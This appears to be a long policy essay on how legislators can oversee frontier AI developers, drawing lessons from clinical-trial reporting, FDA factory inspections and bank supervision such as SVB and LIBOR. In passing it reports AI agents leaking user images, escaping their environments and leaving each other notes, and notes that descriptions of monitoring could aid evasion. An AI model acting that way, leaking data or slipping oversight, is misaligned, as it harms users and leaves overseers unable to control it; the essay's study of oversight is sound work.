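Frontier developers hold information that could do real damage if it leaked. A transcript of an agent breaking into a system may show others how to repeat the attack, at least until the flaw is fixed. A description of how a company monitors its agents would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. Training methods are worth a great deal to competitors. Every official, legislator or auditor who receives such material is another person who could leak it by mistake or whom a spy could target.

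Even modest access carries some risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people who can only send queries to a model may be able to extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation on its answers.

This argument applies to all four tools. It is weakest against written questions, because the minister already has the information and can leave out the sensitive parts, and strongest against inspectors, who see the most.

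The developers leak too, which is part of the answer. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the company would not say when the images had appeared or whether they showed real people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises a later Reuters investigation, in which five sources described concerns, dating back to before ChatGPT, about access to the company's code and research. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. Leaks at the company mean that refusing to share would not keep the secrets safe, though they do not make leaks elsewhere harmless.

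Another answer is to share less information but choose it more carefully. Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access to a model, more queries and more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and gave them three tasks.

When the auditors estimated whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped them more than seeing inside the model. To detect lies by large language models, they needed to see one layer of the model's internal calculations, but seeing more layers helped little. In the third task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's real response to a query with its response to something else, and seeing inside the model was decisive. So a government could often protect a developer's secrets by giving auditors limited access and more queries, but this would work worst when the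 developer was trying to deceive them. The experiments used thousands of small models and four openly available language models, so the results may not apply to a frontier developer's agents.

Legislators can also ask companies to be specific about what is secret. When xAI argued that AB 2013 would expose its trade secrets, Judge Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had not described its own secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer that had to explain each omission this precisely would find it harder to cite security to withhold embarrassing information.

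### Who decides what the public may read

The debate in autumn 2026 over how much the public should learn from independent reviews centred on OpenAI's treatment of its own outside reviewers. The company had kept the right to cut non-public information from their report. The three safety employees whom it later fired, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, published a letter asking for written reasons and urging the company to keep accepting outside audits. OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found serious breaches of its confidentiality rules, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、安全性研究者3人を解雇* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their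 safety incidents.

OpenAI's position is partly persuasive. If reviewers could publish whatever they liked, a company that admits them by agreement would show them only what it was willing to make public, so they would see much less. A company also has to be able to discipline employees who give away its secrets, whatever the facts about these three.

But a law could protect secrets without giving the developer the final say on every cut. It could send the full report to a public body, as many legislatures already do with secret intelligence, and let that body decide which details to remove before publication. The body could withhold software flaws until they were fixed, and trade secrets for longer if the developer could identify them. This arrangement would still have protected OpenAI's secrets, but OpenAI could not have removed a passage merely because it was embarrassing.

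## Does a legal duty produce complete reports? Evidence from medicines

Who may cut material from a report matters only if the report was complete to begin with. Supporters of reporting duties and people who want inspectors disagree about whether a legal duty is enough to produce a complete report. The laws on frontier AI are too new to settle the question, but drug companies and medical researchers have had similar duties for much longer, and outsiders have measured how well they comply.

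### Trial results

A company or university that tests a treatment on patients is tempted to publish only the successes, which makes treatments look better to doctors than they are. In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring a trial's sponsor, the organisation responsible for running it, to post the results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. The deadline is one year after researchers collect the last patient's data on the trial's main outcome. The law doesn't cover every trial, and people disagreed for years about which ones it covered. The government settled this with a detailed rule that took effect in 2017.

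The first results under the new rule fell due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked compliance as of 16 September 2019. They downloaded the whole register of 316,342 trials and applied the rule's criteria to each one. After excluding 666 trials with official permission to report late, they found 4,209 trials whose results were due.

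| What the sponsor had done | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted results on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted results late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Submitted nothing | 1,523 | 36.2% |

So sponsors had broken the law in 2,487 cases, and the share reporting on time had not risen since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues found no fines or other public enforcement of the rule by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency responsible. They estimated that strict enforcement would have brought in more than $4 billion. When they asked the FDA about this, an official replied that its goal was "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

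The problem was that sponsors could see nobody was paying fines, not that the fines were too small. By then the FDA could fine a sponsor up to $12,103 a day for each trial, or about $4.4 million for a year's delay. That is more than four times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors, after adjusting for differences between their trials. Organisations that ran many trials also did far better than those that ran few. The US government had the worst record, reporting only 31.4 per cent of its trials on time. The companies' record is mildly encouraging for AI, since frontier developers are large companies with legal departments. But DeVito and colleagues also found that once a trial was overdue, a company was less likely than other sponsors to report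 it at all. That would fit companies reporting routinely but deliberately holding back a few results, although the register doesn't record motives.

Compliance may have improved a little since then. The FDA (2026) announced that 29.6 per cent of the trials it considered very likely to be covered had no results on the register. The figure for 2019 was 36.2 per cent, but the two may not be comparable. The law firm King & Spalding pointed out that the FDA had not said what period it examined, and a court ruling in February 2020 had extended the duty to older trials.

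On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said, "Far too often, companies are suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but the messages again asked for voluntary compliance. Some of the messages seem to have gone to sponsors who had valid permission to delay reporting or whose results were still under review, according to Citeline, a company that sells data to the drug industry.

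Formal enforcement has been rare. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, calls it "sporadic" and notes that the FDA issued its first public notice of noncompliance only in 2021. The most recent notices went to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The FDA can fine sponsors who ignore such a notice, but it does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

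### How outsiders count missing results

DeVito and colleagues could identify late results without help from the FDA or the sponsors, because a sponsor has to register a trial near its start, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The entry includes the trial's expected completion date, so anyone can add a year, look for results and see which sponsors are late.

The researchers turned their method into a public website that names each sponsor and each overdue trial. Its front page, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, reads: "The FDA are not publicly tracking compliance. So we are, here." The institute, part of the University of Oxford, was still updating the site in November 2026. Careless record-keeping doesn't easily excuse a sponsor, since the sponsor is legally responsible for the accuracy of its entries.

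Legislators could copy part of this for AI. California keeps developers' incident reports confidential, so no university group can count them or compare companies. The state could publish each developer's name and the dates of its reports while keeping the technical details secret. Even small gaps in a public register can limit what researchers can study. ClinicalTrials.gov withholds one field for commercial reasons, and DeVito and colleagues had to leave out trials when they needed that field to tell whether the law applied.

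But publishing incident reports would not reveal the missing ones. A trial is registered before it produces any results, but nobody can register a safety incident before it happens. If a developer reports no incidents for a year, outsiders can't tell whether it had none, failed to notice them or chose not to report them.

A legislature could partly solve this problem by keeping a register of the activities in which incidents occur. Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers tell governments about training runs in advance. If a law also required a report at the end of each run, even if nothing had gone wrong, the government could see when a report was missing. A false report would be easier to punish than silence, because somebody at the company would have had to sign it. Developers carry out too many runs to list individually, so the register would have to list models or whole series of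 tests.

The FDA already uses a similar arrangement for some studies that it asks companies to do after it approves a drug. Each study has a description and a timetable, so the agency knows what to expect and when. Companies' record is better here than for trials in general, though the evidence is mixed. RAPS's *Study*, an article from a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, describes research published in July 2026. The research found that companies had completed the studies set at approval for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them. Two months later, Hilzenrath (2026) reported in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of follow-up studies were behind schedule. Both findings can be true because a company can finish a study years late. Patients take the drug in the meantime.

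### Side effects

Side effects are closer to AI incidents, since neither happens on a schedule. Most countries rely on doctors, nurses and patients to notice when a medicine may have caused harm and tell the regulator or manufacturer. In Britain and the United States, this reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors.

In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed studies of how many side effects go unreported. In these studies, researchers looked for side effects more thoroughly than usual, for instance by monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices, and then checked how many of the cases they found had reached the official reporting system. The review covered 37 studies from 12 countries, which gave 43 estimates, according to *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, a later article that summarises it. The median estimate was that 94 per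 cent of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent. Under-reporting was about as common in hospitals as in general practices.

Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often than less serious ones, but in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85 per cent of cases still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives an extreme example from Canada involving toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal condition in which large areas of skin come away from the body. Researchers counted 674 episodes over six years, and the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4 per cent of them. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6 per cent of severe skin reactions.

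The 94 per cent figure mostly describes busy doctors with no legal duty to report, though it often appears in arguments about whether companies can be trusted. Drug companies do have a legal duty. In the United States, a company must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it, and it risks its licence and large lawsuits if it hides one. The figure therefore doesn't show that a frontier developer with a legal duty would conceal 94 per cent of its incidents.

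The figure shows that a company's duty to report can achieve little when the company hears about few of the cases. A manufacturer can report only what doctors and patients tell it. A frontier developer is better placed in one respect, because it runs its own tests and keeps the logs. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice what their own models had done, so a reporting duty would work better alongside the monitoring duty that OpenAI has proposed.

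Companies have also broken their legal duty to report. *Why are there deadly drugs?*, a medical article that also cites the 94 per cent figure, refers to documented cases in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported. A disguised report is harder to detect than a missing one because the regulator's file looks complete.

The Swiss company Roche is probably the most relevant case for the argument about inspectors. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that British inspectors on a routine visit had found about 80,000 reports that Roche had collected through a programme for American patients but never assessed. About 15,000 of them mentioned a patient's death, although nobody had established whether the medicines had caused the deaths. Roche was under a reporting duty throughout, and regulators learned of the backlog only through the inspection. The agency could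 judge the missing reports only after Roche had gone through them, and it then concluded that they did not change its view of the medicines' safety.

### Letters from a committee chair

In October 2018, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Research integrity* examined why so many clinical trial results are never published. Out-Law News' *Clinical trials data* reported that the MPs had heard that only about half of trials are published, and that they wanted sponsors fined for failing to publish.

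The committee could not impose fines, so in January 2019 its chair, the Liberal Democrat Norman Lamb, wrote to each of 41 universities that had trials on the EU's register, reminding them of their duties under European and American law. The Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Chair Uses EU TrialsTracker Data* (2019) explains that each letter gave the university's reporting rate, taken from the institute's public tracker. Hospital trusts in the National Health Service (NHS) also received letters. Lamb said the committee would hold another hearing later that year, and Clinical Trials Arena reported that AllTrials, a campaign group, would tell the MPs after six months which universities had improved.

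At its hearing on 29 October, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned institutions with high reporting rates and institutions with low ones. The transcript, *Clinical trials transparency* (2019), contains 212 questions. The Bennett Institute's *Science and Technology Select Committee Follows-Up on Trials Transparency* described "substantial reporting progress" at several universities and trusts. The campaign group TranspariMED (2019) reported that Lamb welcomed the improvement but said "Two-thirds compliance is not enough".

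If he meant the share of due trials with results, about a third were still missing. There is no equally good figure for the same institutions before the letters. In 2018 the Oxford researchers found results for 49.5 per cent of all due trials on the EU register, but for only 11 per cent of those run by universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The 11 per cent is a European average, and British universities may have started above it, so comparing it with the later two-thirds probably exaggerates their improvement.

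The improvement also can't be credited entirely to the letters. The public tracker had been running since the previous year, so universities already had a reason to be embarrassed. Transparency International's *Further scrutiny by MPs of clinical trials transparency welcome* (2019), a press release from the same month as the letters, publicised TranspariMED's count of 1,671 British university trials without results. The European Commission and medicines regulators also sent sponsors a reminder that summer. Some universities may also have raised their rates by correcting out-of-date entries, which takes less work than writing up old trials.

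British universities also list many trials on the American register, and a comparison with it gives some idea of what made the difference. In January 2019, according to TranspariMED, 97 per cent of those trials lacked results. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, thirty leading universities still had no results there for 89.6 per cent of the trials that were due to report. The two groups of universities are not identical, but any improvement was clearly small.

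So the same universities, under the same general pressure to be open, seem to have improved much more on the European register. Lamb had sent them their European figures, but European rules also required results on that register, whereas American law covered only four of the thirty universities' overdue trials on the other register. We therefore can't separate the effect of the letters from that of the European rules. They probably reinforced each other, since Lamb could demand that the universities follow the rules, and his letters gave them a reason to take the rules seriously. Britain has since gone further. Under regulations that took effect in April 2026, publishing a summary of a trial's results within a year is a legal duty.

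These letters were no more binding than the ones that members of Congress sent to OpenAI in 2026, but their writer already knew more. Lamb could tell each university how many results it was missing, so the university had nothing to gain by giving a vague answer. Casar had to ask OpenAI how often its agents had escaped, and the company didn't tell him. Onwurah could send letters like Lamb's to frontier developers if she could get the numbers from a public register.

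The universities were also easier to shame than a frontier developer would be, because they depend on public money and trust. Few had strong reasons to hide their results, and many had never got round to posting them. A company that withholds a report of an embarrassing incident has a reason to do so, and a polite letter is unlikely to change its mind.

### Tamiflu

Roche had such a reason with Tamiflu, its influenza drug. The British government spent £424 million stockpiling it in case of a pandemic, partly in the belief that it would prevent serious complications. From 2009 researchers at Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, tried to get Roche's full trial reports to check whether it did. Roche had published some of its trials only in summary or not at all.

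The Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines how the government spends money, reported on the subject in January 2014. It had no power to order a Swiss company to hand over its files from abroad, but it could question the British officials who had bought the drug. The MPs found that experts disagreed about how well Tamiflu worked, and that companies routinely withheld trial results from doctors and researchers. They wanted trial results, including older ones, to be available for all medicines in use.

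Reporting duties usually apply only from the date of the law. Most of the important Tamiflu trials took place before 2007, so Roche could have fully obeyed the American law without posting them.

Roche did give Cochrane the reports, but it had agreed to do so in April 2013, nine months before the committee's report, after years of pressure from the researchers and the medical journal *BMJ*. In April 2014 Cochrane concluded that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Roche disputed the analysis.

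The committee therefore did little to get the data released, but it produced an official account of how the government had bought a drug without seeing all the evidence. A committee could do the same for frontier AI. When a government department buys a model, MPs can ask the department's officials what safety evidence they saw before signing the contract, and the officials have to appear and answer.

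### Surprise visits to drug factories

Regulators have long inspected factories as well as requiring reports from them. The FDA inspects plants that make drugs for the American market, many of them abroad. *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by Congress's investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that inspectors almost always visited American factories without warning, but generally told foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead. Inspectors complained that the notice made it harder to see how a plant normally ran, because managers had time to fix or hide problems.

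The FDA tried a different approach in India, inspecting factories at short notice. In 2013 the country's largest drug company, Ranbaxy, pleaded guilty to seven felonies related to false data about the quality of its drugs. A month later the FDA sent Altaf Lal, an Indian-born American public-health expert, to repair its relations with Indian regulators. From January 2014 inspectors gave Indian factories one working day's notice or less. They also stopped relying on the factories for invitations and hotel bookings, which had revealed when inspectors were coming.

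The FDA ended the trial in August 2015. In its introduction to an extract from a book by the journalist Katherine Eban, Newsweek (2019) called the programme successful and reported her view that the FDA had halted it inexplicably. The FDA told the GAO that it stopped because it had never drawn up a proper protocol or criteria for judging the results, and because it wanted to analyse the data it had collected before continuing. It does not appear to have published that analysis, so outsiders cannot tell how much more the inspectors found than they would have with notice.

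Congress set aside $3.5 million in the 2021 budget for new trials of surprise inspections in India and China. According to the GAO, the Indian trial began in March 2022, this time with a proper plan for measuring the results, and the FDA completed an evaluation of its first phase in April 2023. The trade publication Pharma Manufacturing reported that the agency was still evaluating interim results in January 2025. *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025) records that in May the agency decided to expand surprise inspections to other countries anyway, arguing that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard".

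The expansion is sensible, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reported that inspectors found more than twice as many serious deficiencies at foreign sites as at American ones, even with advance notice. This suggests foreign factories need more attention. It doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, because foreign and American factories differ in many other ways.

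There is better evidence that frequent inspections matter. A study of FDA inspections abroad between 2012 and 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy and summarised by RAPS, found that factories tended to comply less well the longer they had gone without an inspection. This is only a correlation, but the FDA tries to visit riskier factories sooner, which would tend to hide such a pattern.

The FDA's experience also shows that an AI inspectorate would need a reliable list of places to inspect, as well as a right of entry. In 2008 the GAO found that the FDA didn't know how many foreign factories it was supposed to cover, because its databases were inaccurate. An AI inspectorate would have only a few companies to track, but it would also need to know which models each company was running internally.

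Inspectors also need independent help. On foreign inspections, the FDA has usually relied on translators provided by the factory, and it cannot tell whether they translate accurately or completely. It planned to test independent translators in 2020 but had not begun by July 2025. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face breach had a similar problem because they relied on one of OpenAI's models to read the agents' transcripts. An inspectorate could avoid this by using a different developer's model, if the company were required to let that model read the logs.

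Staffing has been harder to fix. The GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) counted 621 foreign and 444 domestic drug inspections in the 2023 financial year, 36 per cent fewer than in 2019. Inspectors had been leaving faster than the FDA could replace them, because of the travel, the pay and the workload, and many of those who remained were inexperienced. *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* (2024) describes a letter in which members of Congress complained of "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes". Some inspectors consistently found problems and others found none, so the members questioned the inspectors' competence and raised the possibility of misconduct.

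Congress could make that complaint because the FDA records who inspected each factory and what they found. A new AI inspectorate could keep such records from the start and choose at random which visits to announce. Legislators would then learn within a few years whether surprise visits were worth the trouble. The FDA first tried them in India twelve years ago and still has not told the public whether they were.

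## Do inspectors find what reports leave out? Evidence from banking

Economists have better evidence on bank inspections than on the FDA's surprise visits to factories. Every bank regularly sends figures to its supervisor, but inspectors visit only some banks at a time, so researchers can check whether a bank's figures change after a visit.

An inspectorate can fail because its inspectors learn nothing that the company hadn't already reported, or because they find a serious problem and let the company carry on. Bank supervisors have been fairly good at finding problems but less consistent at making banks fix them.

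### How supervisors examine a bank

Supervision starts with returns, the standard figures that banks send in at fixed intervals. Examiners use them to decide where to look when they visit. At the euro area's largest banks, an on-site inspection typically takes up to three months.

In the United States, bank examiners' findings usually stay private at first. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) describe the process in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*. Supervisors give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. They record faults as "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention", and generally set a timetable for fixing them. The bank submits a plan and supervisors track its progress. If the bank is too slow, they can issue a public order, fine it or restrict its growth. The public therefore tends to hear about a fault only after private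 pressure has failed.

British regulators can also make a firm pay for an outside expert to examine it. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them demand a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm, on questions the regulator sets. Regulators used to leave the hiring to the firm and approve its choice, but since 2013 they have been able to appoint the expert themselves. A government could copy this for AI without first recruiting hundreds of specialists. It could choose an organisation like METR, decide what it should examine and charge the developer for the work.

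### What banks admit after a visit

Banks dislike admitting that a borrower won't repay, because they then have to set money aside for the loss. Italian banks send the central bank a report on their loans every month, and in each one they can be too optimistic about repayment.

The Bank of Italy inspects small cooperative banks without warning. Each year it draws up a list of eligible banks, and a computer program picks some of them almost at random. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) compares the chosen banks with eligible banks that were not chosen. After an inspection, the stock of loans a bank classified as bad rose by about 3.6 per cent, and its provisions for losses rose by 3.8 per cent. Both changes came within a quarter of the visit, which suggests that inspectors made the banks admit losses they already had.

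These averages include banks that had little to hide. The inspections also reduced lending by about 2.3 per cent, and it took seven quarters to recover, but banks cut lending only to failing firms. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more people to monitor their lending.

Portugal's inspections were much larger. During its international bailout, inspectors examined the business loans of the country's eight largest banking groups, first in construction and property in 2012 and then across all sectors in 2013. They went through individual loan files and could question the borrowers. The 2012 inspectors sampled loans to 2,856 firms and concluded that the banks needed to set aside another €861 million, about 2.2 per cent of the lending assessed. The 2013 inspectors asked for a further €1.1 billion.

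In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues tested whether banks stopped lending to "zombie" firms, which could not survive without fresh loans, after an inspection. An inspected bank became about four percentage points less likely to refinance such a firm, a fall of 20 per cent. Nobody had ordered the bank to drop any particular borrower, but a bank gains nothing by lending more to conceal a loss it has already admitted.

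After the 2012 inspection, though, the banks changed their behaviour only in the sectors that inspectors had examined. They refinanced failing firms in other sectors much as before. If AI developers behave the same way, inspectors who examine only the models a company is about to sell may have little effect on how it runs the models it keeps for internal use.

The Portuguese programme also took 153,000 hours of work by 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors, and Bonfim and colleagues put its cost at around €10 million. By comparison, the outside review of the Hugging Face breach involved three people and six days at OpenAI's offices. If a frontier developer had to pay for its own inspection, as firms do under section 166, finding enough competent auditors would probably be harder than paying them, because €10 million is a small sum for such a company.

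Supervisors can save money by reviewing documents remotely instead of inspecting banks on site, but the effect may not last. Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis compared desk reviews with on-site inspections in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*. Among 81 large euro-area banks, 22 had on-site inspections of their commercial property lending, 15 had desk reviews and 44 had neither. After an on-site inspection, the share of a bank's bad property loans covered by provisions rose by 12 to 14 percentage points relative to banks with neither, and stayed higher for at least two years. The improvement after a desk review faded within about six months. Supervisors had chosen the riskier banks for inspection, so Jo and colleagues treat these results as associations, not proof of cause.

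Corrections can be much larger at a bank that is close to failing. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) covers American bank examinations between 2000 and 2023. Just after an examination, banks were far more likely to revise figures they had already filed, especially if they were in trouble. These revisions could account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital (the cushion that absorbs its losses) over its last five years. Researchers who use banks' published accounts to ask whether inspectors are necessary are therefore using some accounts that inspectors have already corrected.

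### Lenders without examiners

The move of a regulator's office in the 1980s shows what happens when inspectors leave. The American government then supervised savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, through regional offices. In September 1983 the office for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Texans had wanted the move for decades, and it had nothing to do with the health of the lenders. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of those who stayed were field supervisors, and they were responsible for almost 500 institutions.

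Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) studied this episode in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. Examinations fell by 28 per cent, and most of the rest lasted part of a day instead of several days. Federally chartered lenders still had to follow the same rules as those in the rest of the country, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of losing supervision. By the end of 1985 the affected lenders had raised the share of their assets in risky property lending by about 7 percentage points relative to the others, and had grown 15 to 21 per cent faster.

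An official who read only these lenders' returns would have thought they were growing more cautious, because their reported capital rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points as a share of assets, relative to other lenders. But they had inflated it with items such as goodwill and losses they had put off recognising. Without these, it fell by about one percentage point.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. The growth in risky lending stopped in 1986, when other regions sent the district 250 staff for six weeks. Commercial banks in the same area had different supervisors and showed no similar change, so the region's oil-dependent economy is unlikely to explain it.

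Having almost no supervisors is plainly bad, but a legislature setting a budget also needs to know what a few more would achieve. Hirtle and colleagues estimated this by using the way the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, organises its supervision. It supervises banks through twelve districts, and each district concentrates on its largest banks, so a bank can get extra attention simply because the other banks in its district are small. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's blog, the five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50 per cent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size that ranked lower in their own districts.

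The banks that received more attention from supervisors had 15 to 25 per cent fewer problem loans as a share of lending. The estimates imply that a 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours makes a bank's earnings 9 to 10 per cent less volatile. The closely supervised banks were about as profitable as the others and grew no more slowly, which suggests that close supervision need not hold a company back. But Hirtle and colleagues can't rule out that hidden differences between the banks explain these results, and their data do not show what the supervisors did in the extra hours.

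### How much examiners learn that outsiders don't

Examiners partly repeat what anyone could work out from public figures. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) used the finances, market data and earlier ratings of American bank holding companies to predict 25,245 of their confidential ratings, and could explain 70 to 80 per cent of the variation. The remaining 20 to 30 per cent probably understates what examiners contribute, because examiners also produced the earlier ratings.

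The ratings moved further from the predictions when examiners visited in person or were based nearby. The effect of visiting was small, about 0.03 of a grade, and came mostly from companies not listed on a stock exchange. Stock exchange rules force listed companies to disclose a lot, and analysts study them, so a visit adds less. AI developers also disclose financial information to investors, but their accounts reveal almost nothing about whether their AI agents are leaving each other notes. Inspectors would probably learn more at an AI developer than at a listed bank.

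Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that some examiners were consistently tougher than others, and that examiners overall had become more lenient before the banking trouble of 2023. An AI developer's record could likewise depend partly on which inspector it got.

Inspection might also lead a company to learn less about itself. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) analyses a bank that can build several models of its own risks and choose which to show the regulator. If the regulator can find the others by monitoring, the bank has a reason to build fewer. Similarly, a frontier developer might skip a test whose result could look bad. The argument is theoretical, and the paper still favours close monitoring when the bank has a great deal or very little to gain from the information. But the argument is a good reason to give inspectors the power to order tests as well as to read the results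 of tests the company chose to run.

### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

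Examiners had already recorded many of SVB's faults. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 examiners had issued six findings on how it would cope if it ran short of cash. In May 2022 they criticised the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit. They issued a finding about interest rates in November, after the bonds SVB held had lost much of their value.

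Seven weeks after the collapse, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of what had gone wrong. He put much of the blame on SVB's managers and board, but he also found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When supervisors identified problems, they did not do enough to make SVB fix them quickly. They still rated its liquidity satisfactory when they issued the six findings. In 2022 they began preparing an enforcement agreement over its weak risk management, but had not finished it when the bank failed.

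Barr attributed this partly to policy. In 2018 Congress had loosened the rules for banks of SVB's size, and the Fed had then relaxed its own requirements and encouraged less assertive supervision. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Enough evidence to prove that a bank is in danger may not be available until it is too late to act.

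Tarullo (2026), a law professor who once led the Fed's work on bank supervision, expects serious failures to recur even when an agency's leaders want tough supervision. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* he points out that the weaknesses at SVB and two other banks that failed that spring lasted several years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. One reason is that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Another is that senior officials find it hard to monitor their examiners, and the standard procedures they adopt in response can discourage the judgement that makes examiners useful.

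His argument applies with some force to AI, where nobody has settled how safe a model should be. But SVB is a single case, and people notice bank failures more than the failures supervisors prevented. Correia and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had first faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35 per cent of those that survived.

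They also tested whether tougher supervision made a difference during the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks alternated between state examiners and federal ones, who tend to be stricter, so chance largely determined which kind a bank had as the crisis began. Banks with stricter supervisors admitted more losses and paid out less to shareholders. They were also about 3 percentage points more likely to fail, because supervisors closed weak banks that might otherwise have carried on. Their failures cost the deposit insurer less. The drawback was that these banks lent less during the recession.

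So supervisors can act, and their actions make a difference, but nothing forces them to act. Legislators could change that by requiring an AI inspectorate to tell a committee about any serious finding that a company had not fixed by its deadline. Bank supervisors have a good reason for secrecy, since news of a fault could start a run on the bank. That reason doesn't apply to frontier AI developers, which have no depositors. The inspectorate would have to keep the details of unfixed security flaws secret, but it could disclose the number of overdue findings and how old they were.

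### LIBOR

SVB's supervisors knew about its problems and moved too slowly. With LIBOR, the law gave British supervisors little reason to look.

LIBOR was an interest rate that helped set payments on mortgages, business loans and financial contracts worth at least $300 trillion. Each working day, a panel of banks told a trade association the interest rate they thought they would have to pay to borrow from one another. The association discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest. No bank had to show that it had borrowed at the rate it gave.

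Some banks gave false answers for years. A small change in LIBOR could make a trader's bets more profitable, so traders asked the colleagues who submitted the rate to adjust it. Britain's regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), found at least 257 such requests at Barclays between 2005 and 2009, some about a similar European rate. During the financial crisis, banks also understated their borrowing costs to avoid looking weak. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million.

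Regulators had heard about the problem long before. In April 2008 a Barclays employee told an analyst at the New York Fed that the bank was not posting "an honest LIBOR". That spring, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* noticed that several banks' submissions looked too low compared with the cost of insuring their debts. The New York Fed sent the Bank of England proposals for reform in June, but the false submissions continued. The FSA later reviewed its own files and found that it had received warnings too. Its auditors explained that staff were preoccupied with the crisis and that submitting a rate to LIBOR was not a regulated activity, which Parliament changed in 2013.

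Frontier developers' figures for training compute have a similar weakness, because outsiders can only estimate how much compute was used. Public data may raise suspicions, as it did for the journalists, but the proof that people had asked for false figures came from Barclays' internal messages. An AI inspector would need access to the equivalent records and a law that clearly authorised her to check the calculation.

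### When companies report too much

Banks' experience with money laundering is a reason for caution about very large fines for failing to report, which legislators who have read about LIBOR may want. Many countries require banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), by the economist Előd Takáts, explains how such a system can go wrong. In this model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and decides which to report. The government investigates, and it fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be money laundering. The government cannot tell whether the bank thought the transaction was innocent, so it fines the bank for honest mistakes as well as deliberate silence.

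A simplified version of the bank's decision shows why this matters. Suppose that filing a report costs *c*, the fine is *F*, and the bank thinks there is a probability *p* that it will have to pay the fine if it says nothing. It will report whenever

*pF* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*F*.

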